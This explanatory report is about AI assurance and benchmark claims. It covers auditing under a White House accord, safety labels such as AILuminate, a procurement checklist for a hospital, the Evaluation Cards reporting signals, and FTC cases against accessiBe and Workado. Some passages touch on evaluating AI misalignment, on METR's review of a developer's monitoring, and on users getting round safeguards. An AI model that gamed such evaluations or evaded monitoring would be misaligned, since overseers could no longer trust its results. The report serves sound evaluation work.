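These steps are in a strange order. Conformity assessment starts with written requirements, but the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could usefully spend that month criticising the drafts, although this would come close to helping write the standards it will later audit. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so they will have very little to review.

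Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor's finding that a company follows them perfectly would show little if they are weak. Two companies could both receive clean reports while providing very different levels of protection. Stan also points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could keep its December promise just by signing a contract.

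Desai, Schellman's chief executive, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an independent assessor. Her firm has a commercial interest in the definition, but she is right that it is missing. An accounting firm, a certification body and a research group like METR could all call themselves external auditors. The accounting firm would probably be best at checking whether staff followed a procedure, and METR at judging whether the evidence supports a conclusion about a model. A company that wants a favourable report has an incentive to choose the kind of auditor whose checks it can most easily pass.

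The task force may leave these choices to the industry. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The best-known American example is FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers and can punish its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Clayton used to chair the commission, so he knows the model well. An AI organisation with similar powers and a similar supervisor could set qualifications for auditors and make their reports comparable. An organisation through which the companies only wrote shared standards for themselves would add little to the accord.

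The accord could still lead to useful work. Outsiders rarely get inside access to a developer's monitoring, and METR's review shows how much that access can change a judgement. The auditors' reports would be much more useful if the companies agreed beforehand to publish the questions, the standards and any serious disagreement.

### Are the tests ready for labels?

NIST, the network and METR all distinguish a result from the conclusion people want to draw from it, as does Singapore in its warning about guarantees. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft and the network both start with the purpose of an evaluation, and neither sets a score above which a system is safe. MLCommons, which wants to issue labels, has also written that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

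Assurance bodies disagree about what to do in the meantime. The UK has put off certifying assurance processes, and NIST has declined to draw up a standard list of tests. MLCommons plans to give non-specialists a label now and improve the tests over time, while the publisher of AIUC-1 already has a certification scheme that includes technical tests. The White House accord provides for audits before the standards exist.

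Hospitals and companies are buying AI systems this year, and they will rely on sales presentations if they have to wait for an independent label. A rating from an official test with secret prompts would be much better evidence, despite its flaws. A label also gives developers a reason to submit to testing they might otherwise avoid.

But an early label can be hard to correct. Once buyers require a certain rating, developers will tune their systems to it, and MLCommons will face pressure from companies that would lose their rating under a better test. Labels also leave out uncertainty. AILuminate's error bands can span more than one grade, and a manager who sees only the grade won't know that a second run might have produced a different one.

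Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. Methods for measuring how often a chat system gives harmful answers to a defined set of prompts are fairly mature, and a label could report that rate with a version, a language and an error band. Ruling out misalignment is far harder, and METR's review suggests that no label should yet include that claim. The hospital's question about overrides is between the two in difficulty. The hospital could answer it with staged overrides on its own system, but a general label would need evidence that the answer holds in other hospitals, and no body in the table has a test for that.

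## How to check a claim of governance relevance

The hospital's procurement officer still has the claim "92%, EU AI Act, Article 14" on file, and no assurance body can determine what that claim shows. The officer can find out most of this by asking seven questions and requesting the documents that should contain the answers.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly is the claim, and which system and use does it cover? | The vendor's written claim and the test's statement of intended use |
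| 2. Which version of the test did someone run, on which version of the system? | The record of the run, with dates and settings, and the test's change log |
| 3. What evidence links the score to the claim? | A validation report |
| 4. Who ran the test, and who paid? | The test report and a disclosure of funding |
| 5. Is there a written requirement and a pass mark? | The law, standard or certification scheme, including its decision rule |
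| 6. Who attests to the result, and who accredits them? | The certificate, report or declaration, and the accreditation body's register |
| 7. What are the scope and expiry date? | The certificate and the issuer's public directory |

Starting with the claim saves time because the claim determines which evidence would be enough. An officer who starts with the certificate may spend an hour confirming that it is genuine before noticing that it covers the vendor's management and not the scheduling system. If the vendor can't produce a document, the officer should record the answer as unknown. A missing validation report is a good reason not to rely on the 92% score in an operating theatre, though it doesn't prove that the score is meaningless.

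### Matching the test to the claim

The policymaker's guide from Stanford HAI concentrates on what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. To judge the match, it distinguishes five kinds of validity. For the oversight test, they would come to something like this:

- *Content validity*: the scenarios cover all the relevant cases, including conflicting orders.
- *Criterion validity*: the scores agree with a trusted measure, such as staged overrides.
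- *Construct validity*: the test measures respect for oversight and not reading or exam technique.
- *External validity*: the result holds in other settings, such as a night shift at another hospital.
- *Consequential validity*: the developer has considered what happens when people use the result, for example whether the system obeys managers less often when they write in a second language.

Messick would have put all five under construct validity, but this doesn't change what the officer has to check.

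The guide's main example is GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. It has 448 questions, and experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. The guide considers three increasingly broad claims, that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in three sciences, that it can answer graduate-level questions across the specialised sciences, and that it can reason generally. To support the second claim, a developer would also need to test the model on open-ended questions and on other subjects, such as medicine and engineering. Evidence for general reasoning could include correlations with real graduate exams and results on reasoning tasks outside science.

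Each wider claim omits words from the narrower one, first "multiple-choice" and the names of the three subjects, then any mention of questions. An officer can check for similar omissions by comparing the test report with the sales presentation. If the report reads "matched the answer key on 92% of written scenarios" and the presentation reads "92% on human oversight", the vendor has to justify leaving out the answer key and the word "written".

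The guide's ratings of GPQA are subjective, as it acknowledges, so another careful reader might rate the middle claim higher. It also focuses on claims about what models can do and doesn't cover who paid for a test or who may certify the result. Its most useful proposal for the hospital would require developers in critical areas such as healthcare to state, before deployment, which capability claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for them. The officer would then have a document to consult on the third question, which vendors are currently least likely to be able to answer.

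### The four signals of Evaluation Cards

For the questions about versions and independence, the officer can try Evaluation Cards, a public website run by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. The site collects reported test results and shows what is missing from them. On 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, according to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this project and the Stanford guide, so the two are not independent of each other.

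The site computes four signals:

| Signal | What the site checks | Result in June 2026 | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting | Hardware, random seeds and other causes of variation |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark exists | The median benchmark had 10.7% | Whether the described work was any good |
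| Provenance | Whether the model's developer or someone else reported the result | For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score | Who paid, and whether reporters describe their own role honestly |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters | 94 of 181 groups of scores from several organisations did | Whether chance explains the difference |

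The basic settings are the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, the site also checks for the evaluation's plan and limits, and it found these for none of the results. The hospital's scheduling system is an agent, so the officer will probably have to ask the vendor for them. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

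Missing settings make it hard to explain why scores disagree. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Chance can't produce a gap that large on a test with thousands of questions. The two organizations may have used different settings, or even different models under the same name. A buyer who saw only one score would have no reason to suspect a problem. Smaller gaps need more caution because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark, and on a test with 30 items, two changed answers are enough to exceed it.

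The figures also need a date, because they can change. The home page of EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* later reported that 78% of results left at least one setting undisclosed, down from 96.5%. Reporting may have improved, or the larger collection may contain a different mix of results. The site is still in beta, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, so its numbers and definitions may change again.

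Two related documents define completeness differently. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, it concerns whether anyone evaluated the relevant risk areas at all, but in the paper by Reuel and colleagues, it is the share of a benchmark's documentation fields that are filled in. GPT-5's best-documented benchmarks score 93% on this second measure. An official who had read only the policy guide could easily conclude that someone had tested the model for 93% of the relevant risks.

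### Why good documentation is not validity

Suppose the developer of the oversight test fills in all 28 fields and publishes every setting, and an outside laboratory repeats the run and also gets 92%. All four signals would look excellent, even though nobody would have overridden a schedule. The site expects a benchmark's documentation to cover known limitations, so the developer could write "nobody has compared these scores with behaviour in a hospital" and get credit for completeness.

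Reuel and colleagues describe completeness as showing "adequacy not rigor", and the site gives no grades or pass marks. The EvalEval Coalition tells policymakers that it doesn't certify models as safe or compliant and doesn't replace an audit. An official may responsibly write that a given share of a model's results came from independent evaluators, or that the collection contains no safety evaluation of the model, but calling the model "the safest" would go beyond the evidence.

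Bad documentation counts against a claim more decisively than good documentation supports it. If the vendor can't tell the officer which version of its system scored 92%, the hospital doesn't know whether the score applies to the product it would be buying, however well the test has been validated.

### Sorting the answers

If the vendor has no validation report, the test is a *proxy benchmark*, even if its score comes with a table of legal articles. If a report supports the claim for the hospital's use and covers the current versions, the hospital has a *validated evaluation*. Such a report is easier to believe if it comes from an independent evaluator, but a developer can also produce one.

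For a *certificate*, the officer should be able to answer questions 5 to 7, and the name given for question 6 must not be the vendor's.

Many products come with more than one kind of evidence, such as a certificate that rests on a proxy benchmark. The officer should then record separately that the certificate is valid, that it requires a score on a multiple-choice test, and that nobody has shown that the score predicts what happens after an override.

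### Four claims in practice

The same questions apply to four kinds of claim that buyers often see. The version numbers for the vendor's system are invented, and each sentence in the third column is written as if the officer has checked the facts in it.

| Claim | What it is | Strongest sentence the evidence allows | A sentence it does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulatory mapping on a dataset page, like the one for HUMMBL Governance Bench | Proxy benchmark | "The developer considers these 70 tasks relevant to Articles 9, 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act." | "An agent that passes these tasks complies with Article 14." |
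| A practice-test score from AILuminate | Proxy benchmark, for internal use | "Version 3.1 did well in our second practice run, so we plan to take the official test." | "MLCommons has rated version 3.1." |
| A published AILuminate grade of "Excellent" | Proxy benchmark, run under controlled conditions | "In the official v1.0 test, the grader flagged at most 0.1% of version 3.1's answers." | "At most one in 1,000 users will get a harmful answer." |
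| Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management-system certificate | "On the day we signed, the issuer's directory listed a valid certificate for Anthropic's AI management system." | "Claude is certified as safe." |

The word "considers" is important in the sentence about the mapping because, without it, the developer's opinion would read as a statement about the law. The sentence about the practice test belongs in an internal memo. It includes the run number because a good score means less after many attempts.

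The overclaim about the safety grade is the easiest to miss because its number is correct. The 0.1% is a share of answers, and people send more than one message. If each message had an independent 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who sent 500 would have a 39% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Ordinary messages are much less provocative than the test's prompts, which lowers the risk, while users who know how to get round safeguards raise it. Nobody can work out the share of affected users from the grade.

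### accessiBe and Workado

Overclaiming can also break the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against sellers whose claims about a product's performance are false or lacked adequate evidence when made. Two of its 2025 cases involved mistakes that closely resemble those people make with benchmark scores.

accessiBe sells accessWidget, a plug-in for websites. It advertised that the plug-in's AI could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the leading international standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. One video promised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd*, alleged that many sites with the plug-in still had serious barriers. Some had forms that trapped people who navigate by keyboard, and on one a screen reader would have described a steak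 as a "gluten-free item". accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand.

A buyer should also ask who paid for a review. According to the complaint, accessiBe paid a web-design publication $1,900 for a review that looked independent, and approved the text before it was published.

The FTC issued its final order on 21 April 2025. accessiBe had to pay $1 million and may not claim that its automated products make websites WCAG-compliant without "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The order normally lasts 20 years. accessiBe settled without admitting the allegations. The company's *Our response to the FTC settlement* describes the allegations as concerning the disclosure of endorsements and "caveats regarding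 WCAG conformance claims". This understates the first charge, that the central claim of compliance was false, misleading or unsubstantiated.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the number to a model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other plain writing. The students had also tested the model on that kind of text and published the results. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own for its customers' uses.

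The FTC was less careful in its publicity than in its complaint, and mislabelled one of its own figures while correcting a misleading one. When it announced the proposed order in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate", and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If both published figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the overall accuracy of 74.5% is the average of the two groups, so the model recognised 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human texts. It would then have wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts, compared with half for a coin toss. Workado's claim was still far from the truth.

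The FTC approved the final order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. The FTC's summaries mention no payment, but each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must post a description of it on its product pages within a day of making a claim. Buyers of AI systems would benefit if every vendor posted such a description.

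### What the cases mean for benchmark authors

The FTC charged the sellers, not the students whose model and test results Workado had used. The students had been open about the weaker results, which supplied much of the evidence against Workado. A benchmark author can also publish scores for uses where the test works badly, so that anyone can check a vendor's claim against those scores.

Both cases ended in settlements, which bind only the companies and people acting with them. They don't establish that an academic breaks the law by posting a free benchmark with a doubtful regulatory mapping. An author who uses that mapping to sell testing or advice is in a different position, because the mapping is then part of an advertisement. The accessiBe case suggests that a disclaimer elsewhere may not help. accessiBe had mentioned some of the plug-in's limits in its terms of service and blog posts,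 but the FTC alleged that this was inadequate because the promise of compliance was much more prominent. A headline that claims compliance with the AI Act has the same problem if only a footnote retracts the claim.

The FTC could charge accessiBe without settling what accessibility law requires. In a concurring statement, Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson (2025) wrote that he took no position on whether the law makes website owners responsible for outside sites they link to, such as payment pages. He supported the charge because accessiBe had misdescribed what its product did for customers' own sites. A vendor that advertises "Article 14 compliance" to American buyers therefore can't rely on the vagueness of Article 14, since the FTC could ask what evidence the vendor had when it made the claim.

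The amount of evidence needed is less certain. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring considered the standards for AI performance claims still in development and expected them to require information about how a company trained and tested its model. For WCAG, the FTC could rely on detailed written criteria and on experts who agree that no automated tool can establish conformity without manual testing. Few AI benchmarks that cite the law can be checked against anything as firm.

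Enforcement also depends on politics. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, because it found that the complaint was legally inadequate and that the order burdened innovation. This was the first result of a White House instruction to review all the agency's orders for such burdens, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026). But the FTC objected to punishing a company for what others might do with its tool, whereas accessiBe and Workado had made the disputed claims themselves. The agency still pursues companies over their own claims. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI-powered marketing service.
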